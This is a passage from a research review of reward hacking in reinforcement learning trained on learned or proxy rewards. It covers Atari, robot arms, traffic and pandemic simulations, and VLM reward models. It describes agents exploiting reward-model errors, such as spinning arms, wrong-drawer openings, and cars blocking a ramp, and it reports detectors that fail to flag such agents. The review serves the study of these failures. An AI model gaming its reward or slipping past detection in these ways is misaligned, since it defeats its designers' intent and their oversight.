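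Leike and colleagues thought that even this arrangement could require too much human effort, because someone has to keep giving relevant feedback at the right time. They wanted the agent to help decide when it needs feedback, for instance by measuring how uncertain the reward model is.

### Success classifiers on robots

Other researchers found the same problem in robotics with a different kind of learned reward. A person supplies examples of the finished task, such as pictures of a block in the right place, instead of comparing clips. A network called a success classifier learns to distinguish these from other states, and the robot's reward depends on the network's estimate of the probability that the task is done.

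*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) compared two ways to train the classifier in simulation. The simpler one trained the classifier once, using states from a robot moving at random as the examples of failure. The paper's own method, VICE, kept training the classifier as the robot learned, using the robot's latest states as new examples of failure. If the robot starts to exploit an error in the classifier, the states involved soon become examples of failure and lose their reward. When the robot really succeeds, its states match the examples of success, so the classifier can't learn to reject them.

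The table shows the average final distance from the goal over five runs, for the version in which the robot should succeed at every step. The last column is for agents that received a true success signal.

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point moving through a maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged ant crawling to a goal | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Arm pushing an object | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

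The ant started 3 metres from its goal and made hardly any progress with a fixed classifier. In a second version, which required success only once, it ended up 3.93 metres away, further than it had started. The arm failed too, but the fixed classifier did reasonably well in the maze. As in Atari, a reward that was no longer updated was harmful in some tasks and adequate in others.

Fu and colleagues warn that an agent can learn to exploit a classifier, but they report only distances. The ant may instead have had too little guidance, since a classifier trained on random movement might give almost the same output everywhere along the way. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes better evidence of exploitation, a 2019 case in which a robot arm was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker. The classifier gave a success probability of 1.0 while the task remained unsolved, because the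 arm had moved in a peculiar way that no example of failure covered.

VICE doesn't need a person to label the new examples. It treats whatever the robot does as a failure until it looks like a success. That works when a single picture can show that a task is done, as with a block on a marker, but an Atari game has no such final state. The parallel with the Atari results is therefore partial, though in both cases the reward model kept learning from the agent's current behaviour.

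That learning can also happen between training runs. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019), Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues had people watch videos of a robot arm and draw a curve of its progress towards the goal. A reward model learned from these sketches and assigned rewards to hundreds of hours of stored recordings. The agent then learned entirely from the recordings, so the reward model was frozen throughout the agent's training.

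When run on the robot, the early agents often exploited what Cabi and colleagues call "delusions", behaviours that wrongly received high reward. A person then sketched rewards for some of these episodes, and the team retrained the reward model and trained a new agent. Two or three such cycles were typically enough. Under normal conditions, the final agents lifted a green block in 80% of trials and stacked it on a red one in 60%. They had also learned from more recordings than the earlier agents, so their success can't be attributed to the corrections alone. The team doesn't report how many delusions occurred before or after the corrections.

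For a different task, plugging a USB key into a computer, the same team refined the reward while the robot was learning. In three repeats, the robot passed 80% success within eight hours, after people had sketched 100 demonstrations and then about 65 further episodes. The robot could complete at most 1,920 episodes of 15 seconds in eight hours, so people sketched at least 3% of those episodes, a larger share than the Atari labellers saw over a whole run.

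Both arrangements worked, which suggests that people don't have to make corrections while an agent is training. An agent can finish training on a frozen reward model and exploit it, provided that someone then labels the exploit and trains a new agent, as researchers later did with language models. With a robot arm in a cage, discovering an exploit this way wastes only a few hours.

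## Retraining on and inspecting the learned rewards

A learned reward that trains one agent to play well may not work for another. If the reward model has captured the task, a new agent should be able to learn from it, and the model's predictions should stay accurate on play that the first agent never produced. In three Atari games, new agents trained on a frozen reward model failed this test. Other researchers have since repeated the test in simpler tasks, where they could run it many times, and have inspected reward models to find the cause of such failures.

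### Predicted reward against true reward

Ibarz and colleagues took a trained agent and its reward model from each game, froze both, and recorded the agent's play. For synthetic labels, they used the most successful run. They divided the recording into intervals of 25 steps, and separately into intervals of 1,000, then plotted each interval's total predicted reward against the total that the game awarded. If the reward model is right apart from its scale and zero point, the points all lie on a straight line.

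In Enduro, reward models trained on either kind of label matched the game's rewards well, especially over 1,000 steps. This is surprising because the Enduro model fitted its labels worse than any other model, with a loss more than four times the lowest achievable. Enduro awards points continuously for speed, so the synthetic labeller often preferred one clip to another because of a single point. The model missed these small differences but learned the important events, such as crashes, which was enough to train the agent.

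In Hero and Qbert, reward models trained on human labels were coarse over 25 steps. In Qbert, for example, they did not distinguish between covering one tile and covering two. This hardly mattered over 1,000 steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward model trained on synthetic labels matched the game's reward, but the one trained on human labels did not.

Totalling rewards over long intervals hides errors in timing. Suppose a reward model gives a reward of 1 for each success, but five steps early. With 25-step intervals, a boundary will fall between the reward and the success 20% of the time, which moves dots off the line. With 1,000-step intervals, this happens only 0.5% of the time, so the totals agree almost perfectly. They agree only because this agent never approaches a success and then misses.

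The later collapses therefore couldn't have been predicted from the plots. In Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, the models trained on synthetic labels matched the game's reward reasonably well on the successful agent's play, yet new agents exploited the frozen models in both games. The plotted and frozen models were probably the same, since Ibarz and colleagues took both from the most successful run.

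The fit to the labels did not predict the collapses either. The loss came fairly close to the lowest achievable in Beam Rider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and was 50% to 100% above it in Hero, Qbert and Seaquest. Two of the three games that collapsed were among the best fitted. A good fit means little in those two because most of their labels are ties, and even a perfect prediction of a tie has a loss of $\ln 2\approx 0.693$. If 98% of pairs are ties, the lowest achievable loss is 0.679, and a useless model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.693.

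### Better agents that left worse rewards

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, made retraining the main experiment. They taught a simulated half-cheetah to run, using 2,000 synthetic labels on 50-step clips, which arrived in 50 equal batches. They varied only the agent's total training time, from 1 million to 8 million steps, so it had 20,000 steps between batches in the shortest runs and 160,000 in the longest. They did ten runs at each length, froze the ten resulting reward models, and trained five new agents from scratch on each, for a total of 50 new agents per length.

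The longer the original agents trained, the better they did, but new agents trained on the resulting reward models did worse. The 8-million-step runs produced the best original agents, yet new agents trained on the reward models from those runs performed worst.

McKinney and colleagues think the labelled clips explain this. In the 8-million-step run that they plotted, the clips were concentrated at high true reward because the agent became good early in the labelling. In the 1-million-step run, the clips covered the range from poor to good much more evenly. A new agent starts by flailing, and if few labels compare flailing with slightly better movement, the reward model has little basis to guide the agent from one to the other. They didn't test this hypothesis by adding clips of poor movement to the narrow datasets.

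Some of these failures may not be gaming. McKinney and colleagues judged the new agents by their true reward, which would be low whether an agent exploited an error in the learned reward or never learned to run.

Their result casts some doubt on how the 2018 team chose its reward models, since the highest-scoring run may not produce the best one. But most of the Atari labels came early in training, which should have given those models better coverage than the half-cheetah's evenly spaced labels provided. The result also adds to the short-training explanation, because when an agent trains only briefly between labels, the labels cover more of the stages between bad play and good.

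In a 10-by-10 grid with a reward in one corner, however, training the original agent for longer did not clearly harm its successors, which did slightly better than the originals. McKinney and colleagues suggest that an agent in such a small world either finds the best policy or fails to explore at all, which leaves little room for a gradual decline. They also caution that the half-cheetah's true reward is essentially a linear function of the agent's observations and actions, and that the failures in Atari may have a different cause.

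### Averaging several reward models

McKinney and colleagues also tested whether an ensemble helps a new agent. They used a 20 by 20 grid, divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap, and rewarded the agent for staying in the inside room. The original agents mostly stayed inside, so the labels covered the outside room poorly, and the reward model's output there was largely arbitrary.

Some new agents trained on a single reward model did much better than the original agent. Almost as many did much worse, earning almost no true reward, because the model had wrongly assigned a high reward to some spot. When trained on the average of five models, every new agent in the 20 runs did at least as well as its original. The ensemble made almost no difference to the original agents, so testing only those would have missed its benefit.

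In the toy example with 1,000 bad states, averaging several reward models can make gaming much less likely. With one model, whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, gaming is almost certain. Averaging three models with independent errors lowers the standard deviation to 0.58, and the chance that any bad state exceeds 2 falls to 23%, or to 0.4% with five such models.

In practice, the reward models in an ensemble share some errors because they learn from overlapping labels, and averaging their outputs doesn't remove those errors. An ensemble might have closed some of the loopholes that new agents found in the 2018 test, but near misses seem like an error the networks would have shared.

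### Accurate on the labels and wrong for the agent

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues studied shared errors of this kind. They recorded an expert agent performing a task, with anywhere from none to all of its actions replaced by random ones. They compared 324 of these recordings in every possible pair, which gave 52,326 synthetic labels, nearly eight times as many as a full Atari run. In Reacher, an arm had to move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot had to bring food on a spoon to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it had to scratch a spot on a person's arm. New agents trained for a million steps on each frozen reward model, with three runs per task.

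| Task | Accuracy on unseen labels | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward | Predicted reward of the two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277 and 124 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The last column shows whether an agent gamed the learned reward or just trained poorly. If the failing agent had just trained poorly, the reward model would have given the successful agent a higher total, but in all three tasks the failing agent's total was higher.

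The Reacher agent folded its arm and spun. In the recordings, joint speed was slightly correlated with high reward, so the model had learned a small positive weight on it. That weight barely affects the predictions at ordinary speeds, but a spinning arm moves far faster than the arms in the recordings, and the speed term then outweighs everything else. In almost every Feeding recording, the spoon approached the face from the front. The reward model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance, so the robot could earn more reward by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

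Joint speed is a distractor, an input with no direct bearing on the true reward. Tien and colleagues removed the distractors from Reacher step by step, and performance rose almost linearly. Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding, because the misleading input was the position of the spoon, which the reward model needs.

Labelling errors also harmed the agents' behaviour in ways that the reward models' accuracy did not reflect. Tien and colleagues simulated labellers who chose at random between clips of similar value, discounted early events, skipped pairs of poor recordings or flipped 10% of their answers. The reward models' test accuracy stayed high, but the agents' performance fell sharply. Choosing at random between similar clips made less than 3% of the labels wrong. Some reward models that were 99.5% accurate on held-out labels led to worse behaviour than others that were 98.5% accurate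 and had been trained on less data.

In another experiment on Feeding, the reward model's input left out the food, although the labels still depended on it. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded in 4% of trials. When the reward model's input included the food, the success rate was 97%. An agent that also lacked information about the food, but trained on the true reward, succeeded in 99% of trials. The reward model therefore needed that information to learn the reward, even though the agent could do the task without it. An Atari reward model has a similar limitation because its input is only four frames, which leaves out anything that happened earlier.

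The half-cheetah was a partial exception. With 780 labels, its reward model again scored a poor agent above a good one, but with 7,140 or more it was roughly right. Tien and colleagues attributed this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed. McKinney and colleagues had trouble with the half-cheetah when their clips came from an improving agent. The recordings in Tien's study ranged from random to expert movement, so the contrast fits the coverage explanation, although the studies also used different numbers of labels.

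Tien and colleagues tried a procedure close to online labelling, which should correct a spinning arm quickly because a labeller would see it in every clip. They took ten recordings from the latest agent, compared them with each other and with all the old recordings, updated the reward model and the agent, and repeated the cycle 50 times. The agent still performed poorly, and the reward model was still accurate on test data. This is the most direct evidence that online labelling does not always fix a faulty reward, but it is preliminary, as they acknowledge. Each cycle updated the agent only briefly, and the agent had already trained on the faulty reward before the first cycle, whereas the Atari agents received corrections from the start.

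They also tried to keep the agent near the recorded behaviour by subtracting a penalty whenever a second network classified its movements as unlike the recordings. Performance got worse, and the agent apparently exploited the second network as well.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid tasks around such misleading clues. In three of them the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. Agents that walk to the goal and stop have still water there, so a reward model may learn to reward still water, which an agent can get by standing still anywhere. In a task with lava to avoid, the standard method averaged a return of 8.7 over five runs with a standard deviation of 12.8, because some reward models learned the right clue and others didn't. A method that chose the most informative recordings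 to label, and ranked them all against each other, averaged 17.7 with a standard deviation of 2.0. Chen and colleagues built new tasks because, in their view, Atari and MuJoCo can't easily test for this confusion. If so, its absence from the early Atari and MuJoCo results is weak evidence that the method used there avoids it.

### Measuring a reward without training an agent

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for a way to judge a reward model directly. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC, a distance between two reward functions measured over a chosen set of steps. EPIC ignores differences that can't change which policy is best, such as scale. In the paper's tests, a learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward predicted how well agents trained on the learned reward would do, even in new environments.

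*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) found that EPIC often failed at comparing learned reward models. In Reacher, EPIC scored a model trained on preferences as closer to the true reward than one trained directly on reward values, but agents trained with the preference model did worse. EPIC failed because it also tests the models on steps unlike any in their training data.

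The choice of steps can change which reward model appears closer to the true reward. Tien and colleagues compared two Feeding models, one trained on error-free labels and one on labels from the random chooser. On the recordings, the model trained on the random chooser's labels was closer, at a distance of 0.136 against 0.165. On the states that agents visited during training, it was further away, at 0.164 against 0.130. A larger reward model was likewise closer than a smaller one on the recordings and further away on what the agent did. A good measurement therefore needs the states that a future agent will seek out, which nobody has before training that agent.

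### Searching for errors before the agent does

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed to invent those states. Their method, ReQueST, first trains a model of how the environment works, using random play. It then searches that model for imaginary behaviour and asks a person to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. The search looks for four kinds of behaviour:

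- behaviour on which several reward models disagree,
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward,
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward,
- behaviour unlike anything labelled so far.

Searching for the highest predicted reward serves the same purpose as testing a frozen reward model, but earlier. The search finds behaviour that the model overrates, so the person can correct the error before any real agent finds it.

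Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with labelling the current agent's behaviour, as in the Atari work. In a navigation task, the agent trained from a corner near the goal and then had to start from the opposite corner, with a trap in the way. The online labels hardly ever covered the trap, because the agent didn't need to go there during training. The reward model also extrapolated wrongly, rewarding the agent for moving past the goal. From the new corner, agents trained this way never reached the goal, and 75% of their attempts ended in the trap. With ReQueST, the reward model correctly identified every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap.

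That task was designed to make ordinary labelling fail. A car-racing game gives a fairer comparison because the starting conditions didn't change, and ReQueST did better there too. The ordinary method's clips had too little variety and seldom showed the car leaving the road.

ReQueST depends on its model of the environment. If the search ignores what can really happen, it may produce images that would never appear in the game and that a person couldn't judge. In car racing, the best results came from restricting the search to behaviour that was possible under the model, but in the navigation task the search had to drop that restriction to find the trap. Programs provided the labels in all these tests. In Montezuma's Revenge, a model trained on random play would learn very little about the later rooms.

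### Tests and audits since 2025

More recent work on control tasks mostly confirms that it matters how well the training data covers the states an agent visits. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) traced most of its failures on simulated robot-arm tasks to states that an agent might explore but that were missing from the data, where the inferred reward was sometimes hackable. It suggests repeatedly collecting labels on the states that agents visit. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) used a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, as a reward model without further training. On a nut-assembly task, the model often reported success too early, and the agent's predicted reward rose throughout training even though the agent never completed the task.

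*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports better results on the retraining test of McKinney and colleagues. Its method corrects a hand-written reward using labels that each compare the current agent with a fixed reference policy. New agents trained on the corrected reward came close to the best achievable results in simulations of motorway traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing. A random reference policy worked about as well as a sensible one, perhaps because it keeps examples of poor behaviour in every batch of labels, which the half-cheetah runs did not do.

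New agents trained for much longer than the repair process had used did as well or better in traffic and pandemic control, but got worse in insulin dosing. The paper recommends training a new agent for the same number of steps as during the repair. A reward that is safe only for a limited time fits the explanation that short training kept agents from gaming rewards, but this happened in only one of the three tasks.

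Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CriticHack* that a rising success rate can hide gaming. They trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a frozen reward model called Robometer that scores camera images. Success rose from 17% to 27%, but the share of attempts in which the robot failed and opened the wrong drawer also rose, from 14% to 25%. When they trained the same policy on the true outcome instead, success rose to 31% and the wrong-drawer rate stayed near its starting point.

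Robometer scored successes above attempts that opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time. It had looked more accurate because it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but most failures achieved almost nothing and were easy to mark down.

Suppose that training may not move the policy too far from where it began. The best policy under that limit multiplies the initial probability of each outcome by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward:

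$$p_{\text{new}}(x)\propto p_{\text{old}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ allows a larger change. Take starting rates of 17% for success, 14% for the wrong drawer and 69% for other failures. If the first two outcomes earn 1, the others earn 0 and $\beta=1$, the new rates are 30%, 25% and 45%. An outcome doesn't have to score higher than success to become more common. It needs only to score higher than whatever it replaces.

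Luo and colleagues used this rule as an audit before training. It requires only recordings of the initial policy, and its predictions held in all nine sets of experiments that tested it. In a block-stacking task, they predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong, and in that arrangement the share of attempts that stacked the wrong block rose from 20% to 69%. The drawer result also held on a physical robot arm, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% to 24%.

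A plot like the early ones would show predicted reward and true success rising together, which is normally taken as a good sign. Atari scores are less likely to hide an exploit this way, because an agent loses points whenever it wastes time on one, but a moderate loss could be mistaken for slow learning. Luo and colleagues also needed only 40 rounds of 126 attempts to produce the effect. The robot already opened the wrong drawer fairly often, so it didn't have to search for an exploit and could learn one even in a short run.

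### What good behaviour proves

An agent's good behavior shows that its reward model led one learner, from one starting point and through one series of updates, to a good policy. That is enough for someone who only wants to use that policy in the same environment. McKinney and colleagues argue that the reward can then be discarded, and that the method is better described as a way of learning policies, with the reward as a useful aid.

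Even a successful retraining run is only modest evidence that the reward model would be safe for a different agent, a stronger algorithm or a longer run. In the two-room task with a single reward model, only some of the new agents did well, so a single retraining run could easily have produced a successful one.

The early agents could therefore behave well without good reward functions. While labels keep arriving, the reward model only has to be roughly right about what the agent is doing now and what it is likely to try next. This is far easier than describing the whole task, and a few thousand labels can be enough.

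## Experiments with larger agents and longer training

If small networks or short training explain why the early agents rarely gamed their rewards, stronger agents should game the same rewards more. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested this with nine flawed, hand-written proxy rewards.

### Nine flawed rewards

The researchers used four simulated tasks: steering automated cars through traffic, setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, dosing insulin for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. For each task, they wrote a true reward and at least one proxy with a deliberate flaw. They trained agents on the proxy and scored them on the true reward.

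The main experiment varied the width and depth of the agent's networks. Depending on the task, the largest had 100 to 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest. The table shows the outcome for each proxy.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
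| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
| Pandemic | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Penalises jerky flying too little | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Counts health risk instead of cost to the patient | Yes | No |

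The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, it fell suddenly because agents above a certain size behaved in a visibly different way.

The count of five depends partly on which proxies count as harmful. For a later part of the study, one team member labelled traffic and pandemic agents as acceptable or problematic by comparing their true rewards. The table counts only one of the two misweighted traffic proxies as harmful, but seven of ten agents trained on one and nine of twelve trained on the other were labelled problematic. The experiment also enlarged the policy network together with the network that estimates future reward during training, so some of the effect may come from better estimates.

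### The car that stopped on the ramp

In the merging task, simulated human drivers fill a highway, and the agent controls cars that have to join it from a ramp. The designer wants a short average commute, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small agents merged and slowed the traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged.

Some invented numbers show why stopping pays. Suppose there are 20 cars on a one-kilometre stretch of highway and one on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all 21 drive at 20 metres per second, so the average speed is 20 and every commute takes 50 seconds. If it stops, the other 20 drive at 25 metres per second. The average speed is then $20\times25/21\approx 23.8$, so the proxy prefers stopping. The 20 moving cars take 40 seconds each, and the average commute is

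$$\frac{20\times 40+w}{21}$$

where $w$ is the time the ramp car spends waiting. This passes 50 seconds once $w$ exceeds 250, and it keeps growing. The proxy counts the stopped car as a single zero among 21 speeds, however long it waits.

A small network could presumably have stopped its car too, since even the smallest can produce the constant output needed to brake in every situation. For this proxy, Pan and colleagues' example of acceptable behaviour was an agent with a single layer of four hidden units. Network size seems to have affected which behaviour training found, but the study doesn't explain how. The result therefore supports the small-network explanation in practice, but not the idea that small networks are unable to represent exploits.

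In the pandemic task, where the proxy reward left out political cost, larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals showed signs of trouble. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the true reward fell because early restrictions are unpopular.

The insulin case is a conflict between two reasonable goals. Larger agents lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin. At the study's prices of \$1,350 for an emergency visit and \$0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units, but the larger agents' treatment still cost more overall. A designer who cared most about health would have called those agents better. In all three cases, the flaw in the reward affected ordinary behaviour throughout the task, which probably made it easier to find than a rare situation that the reward got wrong, such as the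 near misses the Atari agents found.

### Finer control and better information

Pan and colleagues also strengthened agents in ways other than enlarging the network. In the traffic task, they rounded the agent's chosen acceleration to a coarse or fine grid. Finer control left the proxy reward roughly constant and lowered the true reward. In the pandemic task, they gave the agent better information by testing more of the population for infection. The proxy reward again stayed about the same, and the true reward fell slightly.

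These two results are weaker evidence of gaming, because the agents did not gain proxy reward from the change. When several policies earn nearly the same proxy reward, training does not strongly favor the one with the highest true reward. Finer control adds more such policies. An Atari agent has only 18 joystick moves, whatever its size, so it could not become stronger through finer control.

The team also checked whether the proxies were poor measures of the true reward. Over 30 episodes per agent, proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most cases, both early in training and when proxy reward peaked. No hacking occurred where the correlation was very high, but a positive correlation alone did not prevent it. Of the cases tested, only the speed proxy in the merging task was negatively correlated with true reward, and it led to the worst hacking.

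### How sudden the changes were

Pan and colleagues call the four abrupt cases phase transitions and caution that someone extrapolating from smaller agents would have had little warning of them. In the merging task, a developer could have tested a series of small agents, seen each one merge properly, and then deployed a larger one that blocked the ramp.

The change is sudden as agent size increases, but not necessarily during training, because each point in the comparison is a separately trained agent. A large agent might have gradually learned to stop its cars over many updates, and a person labelling its current behaviour could have noticed. The finding is therefore a stronger warning against reusing a frozen reward model with a larger agent than against online labelling.

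To catch such changes without the true reward, the team tested detectors that compared an agent's choices with those of a trusted smaller agent in the same situations and flagged the agent if the two differed too much. None of the detectors in their main comparison was reliable across tasks. On the pandemic proxy, one detector rated a problematic agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one 88% of the time, while another did so 45% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The detector that did best on the pandemic proxy fell to 57% on the traffic proxy that measured speed only near the merge.

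### Riverraid

Riverraid is the closest of the four tasks to the early experiments, and larger networks did not lower the true reward there. One proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive and penalised shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger agents shot less often, but they flew better and survived longer. Their scores still rose because the game awards points for passing checkpoints.

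Some agents did game this proxy by exploiting a simulator bug that holds the plane still at the start of a level while the game continues. A stationary plane survives without shooting, so it collects a high proxy reward. Pan and colleagues don't say whether larger agents found the bug more often. The "no" in the table therefore means that the score did not generally fall as networks got larger, though individual agents could still game the proxy.

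The table lists no misalignment for the other Riverraid proxy, which penalised jerky flying too little. But when the team used this proxy to study training length, the true reward rose at first and then fell as training continued.

The two results probably come from different experiments. The table appears to summarise the comparison of network sizes, while the curve follows an agent through training. Suppose the true reward is the number of frames survived minus 5 for each jerk, and the proxy subtracts only 1 for each jerk.

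| Stage of training | Frames survived | Jerks | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 | 10 | 90 | 50 |
| Middle | 300 | 30 | 270 | 150 |
| Late | 400 | 80 | 320 | 0 |

At first the agent learns to survive, which raises both rewards. Later it survives for more frames by swerving, which the true reward penalizes. If all the runs in the size comparison stopped at the middle stage, a larger agent could do better on both rewards, even though longer training would harm it too. Network size may also make little difference to how jerkily an agent flies.

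This curve supports the short-training explanation, and its shape matches the rise and fall that Karwowski and colleagues predict. But it covers only one proxy in one game, and no published experiment tested the effect of training length on the other eight.

### Small networks that gamed their rewards anyway

This study kept its proxies fixed, so it isolates the effect of a stronger agent. It can't show what a stronger agent does to a learned reward, whose errors may be smaller and more scattered, or whether people could correct those errors in time. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill added labels to the same traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks, and to a small grid where an agent has to water tomatoes.

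The experiments kept the size of each network fixed, but the sizes can still be compared. The pandemic policy had two layers of 128 units. With 312 inputs and three possible actions, it had about 57,000 weights, a thirtieth as many as the 2017 Atari agent. It trained for 384,000 steps, less than 1% of an Atari run. That size and amount of training were enough for agents to exploit the proxy consistently by keeping lockdowns strict when few people were infected.

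A small network and a short run therefore don't always prevent gaming. The comparison with Atari is loose, though. An Atari agent has to use much of its network to interpret the screen, and the pandemic agent started from a policy that imitated real governments. The flaw in the pandemic agent's reward was also far larger than those a reward model would have after thousands of labels.

### Learning a reward from scratch or repairing one

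The main comparison was between the repair method, which corrects the flawed hand-written reward, and a version of the 2017 method, which learns a reward from scratch with an ensemble of five reward models. A program supplied all the labels by comparing long segments in the insulin task and whole episodes in the other tasks. The labels included some random errors. The program gave 361 labels per round in the traffic and tomato tasks, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the pandemic task.

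After two rounds, the repair method was well ahead in every task except traffic, where the 2017-style method matched it with 722 labels. In a check with nine runs per method, repair was significantly better than every alternative in at least one round of each of the other three tasks. No alternative was significantly better than repair once labelling had begun.

The 2017-style method was also unstable, with more labels sometimes making its agents worse and later rounds making them better again. In the tomato task, the true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. After about 1,800 labels, the reward model had been trained on many pairs in which the better episode had more visits to tomato squares, and it had learned to reward every visit. The agent gamed this learned reward by staying at one tomato, even though the system was still collecting labels.

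Several differences from Atari may explain why labelling worked less well here. Each round started the agent afresh and retrained the reward models from random weights, so the models' errors could reappear where there were few labels. In the tomato task, the agent trained for 100,000 steps between updates, the same as in the 2018 experiments. On a small grid, that is 1,000 complete episodes, more than enough to settle on an exploit, whereas an Atari agent would barely have changed. Whether training between updates is short therefore depends on how quickly the agent can learn the task.

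A third method failed, and more labels did not fix the problem. It also learned a correction to the flawed tomato reward, but it relied on labels for the agent's own attempts. The flawed reward is high when the agent stands at a sprinkler, because all the tomatoes look watered from there. The agent headed for the sprinkler in every attempt, and the labels favoured attempts that passed more tomatoes on the way. The correction therefore raised the reward for that part of the grid, which gave the agent even less reason to go anywhere else. The repair method avoided this by comparing each attempt with one by a fixed reference policy, which visits different squares.

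Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried replacing half of the repair method's comparisons with pairs of the agent's own episodes. This made early results worse in the tomato and pandemic tasks, though the pandemic agents eventually did better with the mixture. The Atari agents had mostly avoided this problem, perhaps because they kept acting partly at random.

### Larger agents and learned rewards in robotics

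Recent robotics studies use far larger networks than the early agents. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) covers the largest range of agent sizes, with three robot policies of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. It trained them in a learned video simulator, and a vision-language model with 72 billion parameters judged from the frames whether each attempt had succeeded. A separate physics simulator then measured true success on four tasks.

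| Policy size | Success before RL | Success after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.3% | 41.0% |
| 3 billion | 38.9% | 51.0% |
| 7 billion | 25.0% | 30.9% |

True success rose at every size, so even a policy with thousands of times as many weights as an early Atari agent did not collapse when trained on a fixed learned reward. Longer training also helped. When the task was to put a carrot on a plate, three successive rounds of training raised the 3-billion-parameter policy's success rate from 29.2% to 43.0%, 45.8% and then 54.2%. The later rounds concentrated on scenes where the policy had earned little reward.

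This is still weak evidence about the effect of agent size, because the three policies also differ in design and starting ability, and the main runs lasted only 100 updates. Success rates can also hide gaming, as Luo and colleagues showed with the robot that came to open both the right drawer and the wrong one more often.

That robot's policy had 251.7 million weights, and its wrong-drawer failures increased at every checkpoint as training moved it further from its starting point. Luo and colleagues then froze the whole network and trained only a very small selector, which chose one of 24 fixed random inputs to feed into it. With one of the two training algorithms they tried, the selector gamed the drawer reward so heavily that true success fell in both runs. It could do this despite its size because the frozen network already produced the bad behaviour some of the time, and the selector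 only had to choose the inputs that led to it.

*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) varied agent size more directly. Its reward network learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from an expert's and keeps updating as the agent improves. Shrinking the policy network lowered the true return substantially, while shrinking the reward network from two layers of 256 units to two of 128 lowered it by only 1.4%. Larger policies therefore did better when the reward kept adapting to them, but the experiment did not measure gaming.

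### Larger reward models

Enlarging the reward model has mostly helped. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) compared reward models with 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters in a simulated playroom. The larger models recognised success more accurately in recordings, and agents trained with them earned more true reward.

Agents can improve abruptly as the reward model gets larger. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used four sizes of an image-and-text model to teach a simulated humanoid to kneel. The EPIC distance between the models' rewards and human labels shrank smoothly with size, but the agents' success rate was 0% with every model except the largest. A low success rate with a small reward model may therefore reflect poor guidance instead of gaming.

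*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) also found accuracy to be a good guide when it trained robot policies on reward models of varying quality in three simulated tasks. A reward model's accuracy on unseen recordings correlated strongly with the success of the resulting policy ($r=0.83$). Tien and colleagues' robots, by contrast, failed with very accurate reward models. One reason may be that Lee's team started from policies trained on demonstrations and used an algorithm that steers a fixed policy, so the agents had less freedom to reach unfamiliar situations.

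The finished 8-billion-parameter reward model could still be gamed. When Luo and colleagues used it for the drawer task, it gave an average score of 0.95 both for success and for opening the wrong drawer. Training with it raised wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 26%.

### The missing experiment

No published study of control tasks appears to have tested whether larger agents game a reward model learned from preferences more than smaller ones do. One could freeze the reward model from a finished Atari run, train agents of several sizes on it well past 50 million steps, and record the predicted reward and the game score throughout. Half of the agents could instead train with online labelling, which would show whether new labels still correct the reward model quickly enough when the agent is larger. The reward model would have to be the same size for every agent. McKinney and colleagues varied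 training time with learned rewards on the half-cheetah, but they kept the agent's network fixed.

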